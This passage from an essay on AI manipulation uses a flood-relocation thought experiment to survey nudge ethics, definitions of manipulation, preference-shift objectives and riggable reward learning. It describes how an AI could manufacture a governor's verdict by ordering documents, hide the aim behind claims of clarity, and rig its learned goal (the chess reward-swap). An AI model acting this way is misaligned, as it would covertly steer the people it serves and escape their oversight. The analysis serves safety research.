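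Ivanković and Moles imagine a manager called Carolyn, who can predict what her customers will buy under any layout, including the existing one. When a customer accuses her of manipulation, she replies that she had to pick some layout and could predict the effects of any she picked. Protesters get her sacked, and the remaining staff, who don't know what effects a layout will have, happen to recreate almost the same one. James, who is as expert as Carolyn, then takes over, sees what the layout will do, and leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles can find no complaint against Carolyn that wouldn't apply equally to James.

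Carolyn's predictions are about groups. She can estimate how many desserts she will sell, but not what the angry customer will have for lunch. The predictor forecasts one governor's verdict, so its control is more personal.

Ivanković and Moles conclude that people should stop arguing about whether an expert may arrange things at all and ask whether the arrangement does any good. That is sensible advice for a cafeteria, where the position of the cake doesn't change what counts as eating well. It doesn't help the AI much because, under an idealized reading, the standard for a good outcome in the valley is the governor's reflective verdict, which changes with the arrangement.

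Some influence is inevitable, but that also doesn't excuse every influence. Defenders of nudges sometimes reply that a nudge only replaces one influence with another of a similar kind. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, argues that if this reply excuses typical nudges, it also excuses a neurochemical intervention that seems plainly wrong. By the same reasoning, an AI could justify adjusting the caffeine in the governor's coffee before the meeting because the coffee already affects the governor's mood.

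### Staying silent

If the AI says nothing and lets the governor reflect alone, it seems to escape the third premise, because it doesn't settle which path the governor takes. The unaided governor is equally likely to endorse either option. Carroll and colleagues build this idea into their definition of influence, under which an AI influences a person if that person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. Silence can't count as influence under this definition.

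The AI still has foresight under this definition. Suppose it learns that a courier will bring the dossier on Monday and the testimony on Wednesday. It knows that if it stays silent, the chance of relocation is 0.8, as surely as James knows what his customers will eat. The courier's schedule is better than the AI's own choice only if events the AI merely allows differ in some important way from events it causes.

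Ivanković and Moles think the case for inevitability is strongest when someone has to create an arrangement from scratch, such as a new building or a rule that needs a default. If the governor asks the AI to prepare the file, there is no courier and no existing order to leave alone, so the AI has to put some document first. *Constructive Alignment* applies this to technology in general, arguing that any system that structures an interaction makes some actions easier and others harder.

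Staying silent doesn't carry out the governor's order either. If the AI acts without speaking to the governor, it still needs a forecast, and its best forecast of what the governor would decide unaided is no better than chance. If it waits, the flood may come before it acts.

Carroll and colleagues run into this problem when they consider a cautious rule that permits a course of action only if every version of the person who could result rates it at least as highly as inaction. In many cases, the rule permits only inaction. In the valley, it could also permit too much. If the governor would prefer either project to doing nothing, whichever order they read in, the rule may permit both and not choose between them. If each possible governor thinks the other's preferred project is worse than doing nothing, the rule permits neither, and the villagers stay on the flood plain without protection.

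### Tossing a coin

The AI could let a coin decide which document goes on top. The chance that the governor endorses relocation is then

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

This also denies the third premise, because the coin settles the path. Another benefit is that an AI that commits itself to relocation before the toss can expect endorsement only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when it controls the order. An AI that secretly prefers relocation loses the same advantage. Ivanković and Moles report that some defenders think nobody is under anyone else's control when the layout is random.

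But someone has to write the list of paths from which the AI draws, and the more likely verdict can depend on how the paths are counted. Suppose all the paths on the list are equally likely, and the AI adds a third in which the governor reads half the dossier, then the testimony, then the rest of the dossier. If this path also leads to relocation with probability 0.8, the overall chance of relocation rises to about 0.63. If the AI instead splits the testimony, so that two paths begin with testimony and each leads to relocation with probability 0.3, the overall chance falls to about 0.47 and defences become the more likely verdict.

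Randomizing everything may not even be desirable. Ivanković and Moles point out that a random cafeteria layout might promote iron-enriched food, which is very harmful to people with hemochromatosis, a disorder in which iron builds up and damages the organs. A manager who vetoes that layout is choosing among the effects, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't also veto layouts that do nobody any good. An AI that throws out misleading reading orders before tossing the coin would be in the same position.

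They also doubt that randomization always makes sense. It is hard to say what a random park would be, or how a doctor could randomize the way they explain a diagnosis. An AI can easily choose at random between two documents, but a summary of those documents involves thousands of decisions about wording, and the AI would have to write the alternative summaries before it could pick one at random.

A coin toss looks more reasonable for the valley than for a cafeteria, because most people agree that salad is healthier than cake but not on what should happen to the villages. Even so, the governor may be dismayed to learn that a coin changed the chance of relocation from 0.3 to 0.8. The AI hasn't manufactured the verdict, but the toss gives it no evidence of what the governor values.

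### Refusing to look

Designers could forbid the AI to work out where the paths lead, which would make the fourth premise false. In the cafeteria, this would mean keeping experts like Carolyn out of the manager's job. Ivanković and Moles compare her with Naïve Bill, who has spent a week at "Heuristics School" and understands the effects of just one layout. If Bill uses that layout, the customers can fairly complain, because he could easily have chosen one whose effects he didn't know. Inevitability requires reliable predictions about all the available options, so an AI that couldn't predict where some of the paths lead could still avoid choosing the verdict.

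But the first premise requires the AI to forecast the verdict. If it can forecast what the governor will conclude from the file as it stands, it can also forecast what the governor would conclude with the documents in reverse order. It could remain ignorant of how the order affects the verdict only if a rule forbade it to check. People who refuse to check something important that they could easily have checked are usually still blamed for what happens. The designers could avoid this problem by removing the AI's ability to forecast the governor at all, but they would then have to give up the idealized reading.

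A ban on looking would also be difficult to enforce. Ivanković and Moles cite the philosopher Kalle Grill, who points out that policy-makers can tell human planners to ignore behavioural effects but can't easily monitor whether they do. A trained AI may also acquire a habit of putting the dossier on top without predicting anyone's verdict, if files arranged that way earned more approval during training. Training would then have selected the arrangement that wins approval, much as a search for approval can find a marketing world that nobody designed.

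Ignorance is also bad for the governor, because an AI that doesn't know how its files affect people can't tell that a particular summary will cause panic. If the AI is bound to pick up some behavioural knowledge anyway, Ivanković and Moles would rather have a fully competent Carolyn than a Bill.

### Letting the governor choose the path

One could again deny that the AI settles the path, since the governor could decide which document to read first. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) describes a direct parallel. Employers have to decide whether new staff are in or out of a pension savings plan by default. In one study, making enrolment automatic raised initial participation from 49% to 86%. An employer could try to avoid setting a default by requiring everyone to choose, but that also affects enrolment, producing more than an opt-in plan and less than an opt-out plan. Thaler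 and Sunstein point to a circularity. What people choose often depends on the starting point, so a planner can't select the starting point by asking what people choose. The circularity does no harm where most people would choose the same thing from any starting point, but the valley isn't such a case.

The circle can nevertheless weaken the AI's influence. Suppose the AI offers the governor a menu of the two documents, and the governor picks whichever is listed first 70% of the time. If the dossier is first on the menu, the chance of relocation is

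0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

If the testimony is first, the chance is 0.45. The AI can shift the outcome by 0.2 by arranging the menu, compared with 0.5 by arranging the file directly. If it lets the governor choose between the two menus, and the governor again picks the first one 70% of the time, the shift falls to 0.08. Each time the AI gives the governor the choice, its influence falls to 40% of what it was before.

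That gain is worthwhile, but few governors would put up with more than one such question, and the gain is lost if the governor answers, "You decide, you know me best."

Attention is also limited. Ivanković and Moles describe Jeff, a student whose cafeteria puts up posters about how layouts affect choices. He thinks carefully about his lunch for several days, but when exams approach he goes back to taking whatever catches his eye. A governor with forty files on the desk will probably choose the reading order carefully for only a few.

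The AI may influence even a governor's careful choice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. The governor may ask for the engineers' dossier first because the AI has spent the spring answering questions about rainfall. The paper adds that such a process can end badly even when both the user and the system have reasonable goals.

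The AI could tell the governor which decision each reading order tends to lead to. But a governor who knows that reading the dossier first usually leads to relocation, and then decides to do so, has nearly chosen relocation before reading a page. The governor has more control over the decision, but has used it before doing the reflection that the command called for.

### Foreseeing a verdict and aiming at it

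Someone could accept all four premises and still deny that the AI *chooses* the verdict. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller may foresee that it will make the patient drowsy but not intend that effect. Similarly, an AI might put the dossier first because the testimony mentions flood heights that only the dossier explains. It foresees that the governor will probably endorse relocation, but that isn't why it arranged the file that way.

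Ivanković and Moles think this distinction matters much less when predictions are reliable. They cite experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, in which people often judged that someone who foresaw a harmful side effect had brought it about intentionally. The experiments give their view limited support because, as they acknowledge, people usually didn't judge foreseen benefits the same way. The experiments also concern how people use the word "intentional", which may not settle what is permissible.

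They do allow that an intention might matter when someone harms a person as a means to a good result, and note that none of their own examples has this feature. The AI that maximizes endorsement comes much closer to it, because changing the governor's mind is how its plan succeeds, not a side effect.

Suppose new evidence reverses the forecasts, so that the chance that the governor endorses relocation is 0.3 with the dossier first and 0.8 with the testimony first. An AI that arranged the file for clarity will leave the dossier on top, since the testimony mentions flood heights that need explaining. An AI that maximizes endorsement will move the testimony to the top. Before the reversal, both would have handed over identical files, and the governor would have been equally likely to endorse relocation. An auditor couldn't have told the two AIs apart from the file, but might do so by altering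 their forecasts and seeing which of them rearranged it.

The four premises show only that a sufficiently capable predictor that prepares the governor's file will knowingly affect the verdict, not that it must select the path *for the sake of* the verdict. This unavoidable influence can still do damage. The same file makes relocation just as likely whether the AI arranged it for clarity or to produce that verdict, and a clever AI could probably justify either order on grounds of clarity. But an AI that arranges files for clarity will favour relocation in one valley and defences in another, depending on how the documents happen to be written, whereas an AI that selects paths for their verdicts can keep searching until it finds one that makes the governor nearly certain to agree.

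## Telling manipulation from legitimate help with reflection

Even if an AI can't avoid influencing the governor, some of its influence may still be inexcusable. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of a passenger in a crowded subway car who can't help bumping into people, but deliberately bumps a rival for a job off the train.

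A constraint on the AI therefore has to separate manipulation, which is wrongful steering, from the steering a good adviser does. Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation. Noggle lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement so that they rely on yours). Some of these work by trickery and others by pressure, and it is hard to find a feature they all share.

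### Falsehood

The simplest test counts an influence as manipulative if it works by giving someone a false belief. A political party that lies about the economy to voters who know little about it is manipulative by this test. But people can also manipulate others with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who doesn't want you to board a plane and tells you about recent plane crashes that really happened. The test also counts some innocent behaviour as manipulative, such as a footballer's feint.

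In 1996 Noggle proposed a broader version, which he describes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In this version, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. Bringing up the plane crashes now counts as manipulation, because it draws the traveller's attention to a tiny risk.

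The valley case passes the simple test, since both documents are true. To apply the broader test, we would need to know how much attention the flood deserves compared with the loss of a village, and the governor is reflecting to find that out.

Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. If they are the influencer's own, an AI that sincerely favours relocation does not manipulate the governor, however frightening it makes the flood sound, as long as it thinks the fear is warranted. If the ideals are objective, no one can tell whether the AI manipulated the governor without knowing the correct attitude to the valley.

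### Bypassing reason

Many people describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, but this definition is too narrow if read literally and too broad if relaxed to cover any non-rational influence. Subliminal advertising would clearly fit the literal definition if it worked as well as people imagine, which it probably doesn't. None of Noggle's ten tactics fit, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it. The relaxed definition includes influences that don't seem manipulative, such as graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, from which a smoker may learn nothing new, and a smart suit at an interview, from which the interviewer learns very little about what the candidate is like on an ordinary day.

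The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks instead that manipulators *use* their target's reasoning. They rely on the target's ability to respond to reasons, and interfere so that the target responds badly. This fits the predictor much better than the picture of subliminal messages does, because the predictor's forecast of 0.8 depends on the governor reading the dossier carefully and taking it seriously.

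However, the governor doesn't obviously respond badly, since both documents contain relevant reasons and the governor considers all of them. The first document's extra influence does seem non-rational, because reading order is not a reason for anything. But whichever document comes first will have that extra influence, so a ban on non-rational influence would forbid the AI to hand over the file at all.

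### Concealment

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Concealment matters because people can't consent to an influence they don't know about, and may fail to resist it. The definition fits gaslighting well, and it also explains what might be wrong when a surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation mentions its 90% survival rate but not the 10% death rate.

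*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define manipulation, treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation. It uses guilt trips as a counterexample, because a relative who says "After all I've done for you" hides nothing. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing either.

Defenders of the concealment test can put cases of open influence in another category. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. That definition would make the nagging teenager guilty of coercion, which seems too strong.

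A practical version of the test is to check whether the influence would survive disclosure. Suppose the AI attaches a note saying, "I put the engineers first. Governors who read them first usually choose relocation." If the governor still chooses relocation, the influence has survived, but the governor might either understand the effect and be content with it or be unable to shake it off. The second possibility is realistic, since the order of the cases in the trolley experiments affected philosophers who claimed expertise on them as much as it affected anyone else. The test would therefore pass an influence that nobody can resist, while failing a weaker one such as a compliment that loses its power once somebody explains it.

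A better question would be whether the governor could undo the influence after learning of it. For example, the governor could reread the documents in the opposite order a week later and see whether the verdict changes. This check can reveal an order effect but can't rule one out, because the first reading could have fixed the governor's view for good.

It is also unclear how much the AI has to disclose. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that it is operating. They add that nobody has settled which of these kinds of ignorance make an influence covert. The AI's note about reading order could be accurate and still omit that the AI had simulated a thousand files and picked the one that worked best. Surveys won't settle this either, because asking people whether a system changed them can prompt them to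 answer yes.

### Methods that work whatever the content

The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it gets the result. Moti Gorin similarly defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses both). Their idea suggests testing a method by changing the facts and seeing whether the verdict changes too. Flattery does badly on this test, because "A leader with your courage will see that we must relocate" works equally well with "defend" in place of "relocate".

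But a patient's trust in a doctor also does badly on this test, because the patient would accept bad advice from the doctor as readily as good advice. Yet a doctor who gives good advice in good faith isn't manipulating anyone. The test would also wrongly pass the novel that turns altruists into egoists, if the novel works only because of its content.

The valley case lies in between. Suppose the engineers had found only half the flood risk, and the chance of relocation was then 0.5 with their dossier first and 0.1 with the testimony first, instead of 0.8 and 0.3. The governor responds to the evidence, because the lower risk makes relocation less likely in either order. But at the lower risk, reading order still changes the chance by 0.4. The method's effect therefore depends partly on the content and partly on the reading order. A designer using this test would have to decide how much of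 the AI's influence has to come from the facts.

Gorin's definition also raises the question of which reasons the influence has to track. They could be moral reasons, reasons of self-interest, or reasons that follow from the person's existing goals. The governor's goals are still forming, so the last kind gives no clear answer.

### Intent and incentive

Another approach is to examine the AI rather than its influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent, which people often confuse. An AI has an *incentive* to change someone if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. On one formal account, this requires the AI's action to affect its reward through the person's behaviour or state of mind. The AI has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the change would serve some objective.

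Examining incentives reveals a serious problem with recommender systems, which can increase engagement by making their users more predictable. But a system that chooses maths exercises to help pupils learn also has an incentive to change what they believe, and it would be useless without one. An AI can also manipulate people without an incentive to do so. For example, a language model may copy manipulative tactics from the novels and web pages it was trained on.

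Intent is a more promising test for the valley case. Under Henry Ashton's basic definition, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe, an AI intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. An AI that puts the dossier on top for clarity meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because it gains nothing from relocation. An AI that maximizes endorsement meets all four. This test can distinguish between two AIs that give the governor identical files, which none of the other tests can do reliably.

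To apply it, an auditor needs to know what the AI expects and what it is trying to achieve. These are often implicit in language models, so they are hard to identify. People can also behave manipulatively without a conscious plan. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but the presents look like an attempt to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses her example to introduce a similar question about algorithms. Suppose an algorithm tries many versions of a web page and keeps whichever gets the most purchases. It may settle on tactics that we would call manipulative in a human salesperson, although it has nothing like a human's intentions.

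Michael Klenk's account was partly designed for such cases. He thinks manipulators are careless, in that they use a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons to the other person. This covers an AI that learned in training to put dossiers on top because files arranged that way won approval, and it could also cover designers who never checked for this. Carelessness seems a better standard for the predictor than intent alone, because an AI that forecasts so well has little excuse for not considering how its files influence the commander.

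Even if an AI were careful and truthful, explained its choice of order and had no stake in the verdict, the governor's chance of endorsing relocation would still be 0.8 with the dossier on top. These tests can rule out lying, flattery and searching for a file that produces a chosen verdict, but the remaining influence may still be large.

Shlomo Cohen, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, thinks that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions can define manipulation. In his view, an influence resembles clear cases of manipulation more or less closely, depending on how many of their typical features it has and how strongly it has them. A designer who accepts this could still reasonably use the tests as warning signs, but an AI optimizing against them may find manipulative influences that trigger none of them.

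### Judging the change before or after

Another approach is to judge influence by whether it harmed the person, regardless of the method. Under one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone overall if they would have been better off without it. But if the AI has changed what the person cares about, it matters whether we judge by what they cared about before the change or after it.

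Sometimes the earlier standpoint seems right. Noggle imagines Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning. It would have been better to find an honest way to help, but many people would think the friend was justified, partly because he is upholding a decision she made freely.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues that introduced Bob and the conspiracy theories also gives a harder case. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant learned in training that it could make Alice more satisfied by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is sincerely pleased with the assistant, though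 her earlier self would have been horrified.

If only the later Alice's judgment counts, the AI can manufacture her approval. Her approval is a weak check because people tend to approve of processes that have changed them. But she can never learn that she was wrong if only her earlier judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues illustrate that second danger with Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. Its developers fit it to his preferences at the outset, when he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, even if he would have come to question them himself.

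### Eight objectives for a changing person

Carroll and colleagues formalized this problem as a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. In the usual model of an AI's decisions, a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores each action a that takes the world from state s to state s′. A DR-MDP replaces this function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for everything about a person's state of mind that affects how they rate events. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

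If one course of action is best according to every θ the person could come to have, there is no dispute. Otherwise the model is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which ratings count. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding. One of their examples is Bob, who hates conspiracy theories until the AI converts him. Another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life.

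| Objective | Whose ratings count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI converts Bob, because his later enthusiasm outweighs his early objections |
| Final reward | The final person's, for everything that happened | The AI can ignore every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI may lock in early views, or push Derek into a life he hates |
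| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone improve on their natural course, and may still push Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | The AI is less capable and may still offer clickbait |
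| Privileged reward | One set of ratings that the designers treat as correct | The designers have to pick it, and the AI may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version of the person's | The AI may do nothing unless no version would be worse off |

The failure of the initial-reward objective is the most surprising, because it can lead an AI to change someone's values even though the AI judges outcomes only by that person's present values. If Derek's present values rate being a poet very highly, the best plan by those values is to make him a poet, and becoming one changes what he values. Carroll and colleagues show that there is no limit to how unhappy the later person can be while the AI still earns a high score from the earlier person's ratings.

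Myopia fails for a different reason. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the click is immediate and the loss of the user's trust comes later. A system that looks further ahead may avoid clickbait, but it also has time to carry out slower kinds of influence and benefit from them, so neither a short nor a long horizon is reliably safe.

The privileged-reward objective comes closest to an idealized reading, and Carroll and colleagues place coherent extrapolated volition under it. The objective is sound if designers can identify the right ratings. In the valley, they would have to choose between the ratings of a governor who read the engineers first and those of one who read the residents first.

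ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency plus "unambiguous desirability") is the researchers' cautious rule for choosing a policy. Among the policies that no possible version of the person rates below inaction, it selects one that the AI can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. *Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, criticizes the rule because inaction always satisfies it, and expects that it would often recommend inaction in practice. That worry is fair for contested decisions, but the rule isn't as empty as the criticism suggests, because it still lets the AI install flood sirens if every version of the governor wants them.

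We can't tell from the ratings alone which changes are improvements. A child who hates practising the piano and grows up to love it could have the same ratings as Bob, yet most people would object to the AI's influence on Bob and welcome a good teacher's influence on the child. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right objective.

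They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count. Unlike the predictor, however, human helpers are usually poor at predicting how they will change someone and have limited power to do it.

### Choosing for a self who doesn't exist yet

Philosophers have studied the same difficulty in people's decisions about their own lives. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, draw on two of them. One of them, L. A. Paul, argues that some experiences are transformative in that they both teach you something you couldn't have learned otherwise and change what you care about. If a month with the valley's families would transform the governor in this way, the governor can't fully judge in advance whether to want the change, so asking beforehand wouldn't settle the matter.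 Tomašev and colleagues add that an AI that anchors people to their current values may keep them from having such experiences.

Richard Pettigrew proposes that a rational choice should maximize a weighted combination of the values of your past, present and expected future selves, so that neither the earlier nor the later self has a veto. Suppose an AI can influence which future self the governor becomes, and the governor's possible selves would rate the two projects as follows, out of 10.

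| | Present governor | After reading the dossier first | After reading the testimony first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocation | 5 | 10 | 3 |
| Defences | 7 | 4 | 8 |

Let w be the weight on the present governor and 1 − w the weight on the future one. If the AI puts the dossier first and relocates the villages, the total is

5w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 5w.

If it puts the testimony first and builds defences, the total is

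7w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − w.

The two are equal at w = 0.5. If the present governor has less than half the weight, the AI does best by creating a governor who loves relocation, even though the present one prefers defences. With more than half, it does best by creating one who likes defences. Whether the villages are relocated or defended therefore depends on the weights, and any weight on the future governor gives the AI some reason to produce a governor who is easy to please.

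Pettigrew's theory is about what it is rational for a person to choose, so this doesn't refute it. People deciding whether to have children also influence who they will become, but they can't usually pick the most satisfied of thousands of future selves. The calculation also assumes that a 10 from one self means more satisfaction than an 8 from another. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that philosophers still debate whether we can compare different selves this way.

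### The cost of holding people to their past

An AI that defers to a person's earlier values can also slow the person's learning. Tomašev and colleagues model a population in which everyone has an AI assistant. Each assistant keeps a record M of its user's values V, and at every step moves M a fraction λ of the way towards V. The assistant also pulls V towards M with strength α. The user learns from the environment, which moves V a fraction w_learn of the way towards E, the values that would best suit present conditions.

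Suppose conditions change at a steady speed v. If we leave out random exploration and the influence of other people, the equations settle down when V and M move at the same speed as E. The record then trails the user by v/λ, and the user trails the environment by

E − V = (v / w_learn)(1 + α/λ).

Without an assistant, α = 0 and the lag is v/w_learn. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, the lag is five times as long. The assistant adds this lag by acting on a slightly outdated picture of its user, without pursuing any goal of its own.

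A "trust trap" can also arise in the model. Users rely more on an assistant when its record matches their values, so the two can keep agreeing while both lag behind changing conditions. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that AI systems should adapt as their users change. An assistant that adapted faster would reduce the lag, but the model assumes that there is a best set of values for present conditions, E, which users can learn from experience. In the case of the governor and the valley, there may be no such E.

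### Limits on how far an AI may move someone

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will shape people's preferences, and they set five conditions on how an AI's policy may do so. The person must endorse the outcome afterwards. The policy should not set the person's immediate wants, goals and deeper values against each other, move their preferences too far or too fast, or add to factual errors that affect those preferences. When the person's preferences are uncertain, the policy should also protect their ability to shape their own future.

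Several of these conditions don't distinguish manipulation from legitimate help in the valley case. Both documents are true, so the AI adds no factual error whichever it presents first. The governor endorses either verdict after reaching it and may feel no inner conflict.

The limit on influence looks more useful. At each step t, it compares the person's average preferences under the AI's policy π with their average preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

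Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where d is some measure of distance and E means an average over what might happen. There is one limit on Δ at any step and another on its sum over time. Suppose we measure the governor's preferences by the chance of endorsing relocation, and take the unaided governor's 0.5 as the baseline. Reading the dossier first moves that chance by 0.3, and reading the testimony first moves it by 0.2. A limit of 0.25 would let the AI put the testimony on top but not the dossier, which makes defences the likely outcome. A limit of 0.35 would permit either order, and a limit of 0.1 would permit neither. A neutral-looking number could therefore settle the dispute.

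Averages can also hide influence. If designers apply the formula across many governors, an AI could put the dossier on top for 40% of them and the testimony on top for 60%. The average chance of relocation would be 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5, the same as the baseline. The formula would show no influence, even if the AI had chosen which document to put on top for each governor.

Kanwal and Tran leave the distances, limits and baseline for others to work out, and recognize that these choices involve value judgements. They also admit that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. They suggest that a human tutor might be a better comparison in education.

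The condition about protecting options gives the clearest guidance for the valley. If the AI doesn't know what the governor will value, it should prefer temporary barriers to demolishing the villages. Barriers reduce the damage from a manufactured verdict because a later governor could still reverse the decision. The drawback is that they could fail in the next flood.

Asking people directly which changes they would accept might also help. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and ask again after a change whether they approve of it. Requiring approval both times would protect Alice, who objected beforehand, and would let Charlie change if he came to therapy wanting to. This would be better than asking only once, but the governor might approve of either reading order beforehand and would probably approve of the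 result of either one afterwards. The researchers also warn that platforms' interests conflict with some of their users' wishes, and that respecting some of people's wishes about their own future may be unethical.

### How Anthropic draws the line

Developers need usable rules before philosophers agree. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and colleagues combine several tests. They define manipulation as influencing people's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". They also forbid techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, which is close to the second half of Susser and colleagues' definition. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and make well-reasoned arguments. It may also appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant.

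The rule on deception covers literal falsehoods, and also technically true statements, selective emphasis and misleading implications that Claude uses to create a false impression, so it would forbid the trick with the plane crashes. It also includes a kind of disclosure test, because it defines deception as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't agreed to and wouldn't agree to if they understood what was happening. Under a third rule, Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves by offering balanced perspectives where relevant and being wary of promoting its own views.

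Under these rules, an AI that put the dossier on top because first impressions sway governors would be exploiting a bias and breaking the rule on manipulation. An AI that put it there to make the testimony easier to follow would probably comply. The rules leave room for such choices. For example, if someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it may emphasize that hindsight creates a clarity the owner didn't have at the time. When a person faces a difficult diagnosis, Claude may need to gently find out which facts they want to hear. In both cases Claude tells no lies but still has considerable control over what the person thinks about next.

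Askell and colleagues urge caution because Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They also recommend that Claude treat a reply as a policy, by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message. If a thousand governors in the valley case asked for a file, putting the dossier on top each time would add about 300 endorsements of relocation, even if the AI had no view of its own.

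## Cutting the link between influence and the AI's objective

Anthropic's rules describe the kinds of influence Claude should avoid, so they protect people only from the kinds that somebody can recognize. A designer can also try to change the AI's objective so that it gains nothing by changing the governor's mind. An AI built that way would have no reason to look for forms of manipulation the rules don't cover, and it would avoid what Yudkowsky calls user maximization.

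### A child who picks which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. The parent's answer becomes the child's goal. Success is easier in banking, so a child who wants to be a banker gets a reward of 10, while one who wants to be a doctor gets 1.

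Whether the child really learns anything by asking depends on what the parents would say:

- Suppose the parents agree, but the child doesn't know which career they favour. Asking either parent reveals a fact that was already settled. This kind of learning is *uninfluenceable*, because the goal depends only on facts outside the learner's control.
- Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child then picks a career by picking a parent. This is *riggable* learning, because the learner's own actions can shift, on average, which goal it learns.
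- Suppose each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other. The child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, so the learning is *unriggable*. But the child can still influence the result, because when the parents disagree, the choice of parent determines the career. The child just can't tell in advance which way.

To state this exactly, let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Let h be a complete history of what the agent did and observed, and let e(h) be the goal it holds at the end, or a weighted mixture of goals if it is still unsure. The learning is unriggable if

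Σ_h P(h | π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π, starting from any point the agent might have reached. It is uninfluenceable if some rule assigns goals R to possible environments μ, and the history matters only as evidence about which environment is the real one:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is true only in a looser sense. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any unriggable process has the same average goals as some uninfluenceable process defined over a large enough set of environments. The goals in this substitute process can be strange. In the third case above, if both parents would say "banker", the substitute goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

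In the valley, an AI that learns its goal by handing the governor a file and recording the verdict has a riggable learning process, because it learns "relocate" with probability 0.8 if it puts the dossier first and 0.3 if it puts the testimony first. The process would be uninfluenceable only if the governor had a settled view before the AI touched the file and both reading orders revealed that view. Milli and colleagues' robot is in that position, because nothing it does can change θ.

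### When the average hides the steering

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns one if its opponent wins. Its chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is one half whether it swaps or not, so the learning is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

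Something similar could happen in the valley. Suppose relocation and defences are equally likely to turn out to be the cheaper project. If the AI writes a file that emphasises value for money, the governor will endorse whichever project proves cheaper. If the file emphasises durability, the governor will endorse whichever proves more expensive. The chance of relocation is 0.5 either way, but an AI that wants an easy job will write about value for money.

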